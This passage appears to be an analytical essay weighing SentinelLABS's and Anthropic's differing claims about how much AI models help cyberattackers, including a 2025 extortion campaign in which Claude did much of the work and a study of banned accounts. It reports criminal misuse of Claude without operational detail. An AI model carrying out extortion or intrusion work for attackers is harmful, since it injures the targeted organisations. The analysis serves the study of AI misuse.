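The two accounts disagree partly because they are nine months apart. SentinelLABS found few credible reports of attackers using models to write exploits for newly announced flaws. It cited a supposed exploit for the React2Shell flaw, which caused alarm until researchers found that a model had written the exploit and that it didn't work. Since then, Google has found criminals with a working exploit that a model helped write, and Anthropic has described hackers using Claude to find unknown flaws. SentinelLABS's view of exploits is therefore out of date, but its view of ransomware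 crews may still hold.

SentinelLABS and Anthropic also used different evidence. SentinelLABS studied ransomware crews and relied partly on AI companies' reports, including Anthropic's account of a 2025 extortion campaign in which Claude did much of the work. SentinelLABS thought a well-resourced ransomware group could have carried out every step of that campaign without Claude, but only with many more people. Anthropic based its claim on hand-picked cases from December 2025 to August 2026, which can show that something is possible but not how often it happens.

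Anthropic's cases also support its claim less strongly than they first appear to. It cites a hacktivist, several financially motivated criminals and a state espionage group. The spies were already sophisticated, and nobody has published what the hacktivist could do before using AI. Anthropic describes the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates as among the "advanced threat actors". It says criminals like them were already scouring the internet for ways into networks, and that AI increased the scale and severity of what they did. Most of this is evidence that attackers need less labour, which is close to what SentinelLABS concluded.

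The study of banned accounts offers Anthropic better support. Guru and colleagues rated each user's technical skill and compared it with the rest of the user's risk score. The correlation was only 0.28, so skill accounted for roughly 8 per cent (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. If only experts could do dangerous things with Claude, the correlation should have been much stronger.

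But Anthropic had to infer people's skill largely from their account activity and other traces they left. If it often guessed wrong, the correlation would be weak even if skill mattered a lot. Guru and colleagues also say that more users with low or medium skill were using Claude in live attacks by the second half of the study. That would be direct evidence that Claude helped new people become attackers if those users couldn't have carried out such attacks before, but the study doesn't establish what they could do without Claude.

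Anthropic's claim is about the people and SentinelLABS's is mostly about the techniques, so the two positions are partly compatible. A beginner who used an agent to carry out a ten-year-old attack would support both. SentinelLABS also agrees that models let people with low or medium skill put together working tools, and that newcomers become capable sooner. The remaining dispute is over how many of those newcomers would have become capable anyway, and neither company has data on that.
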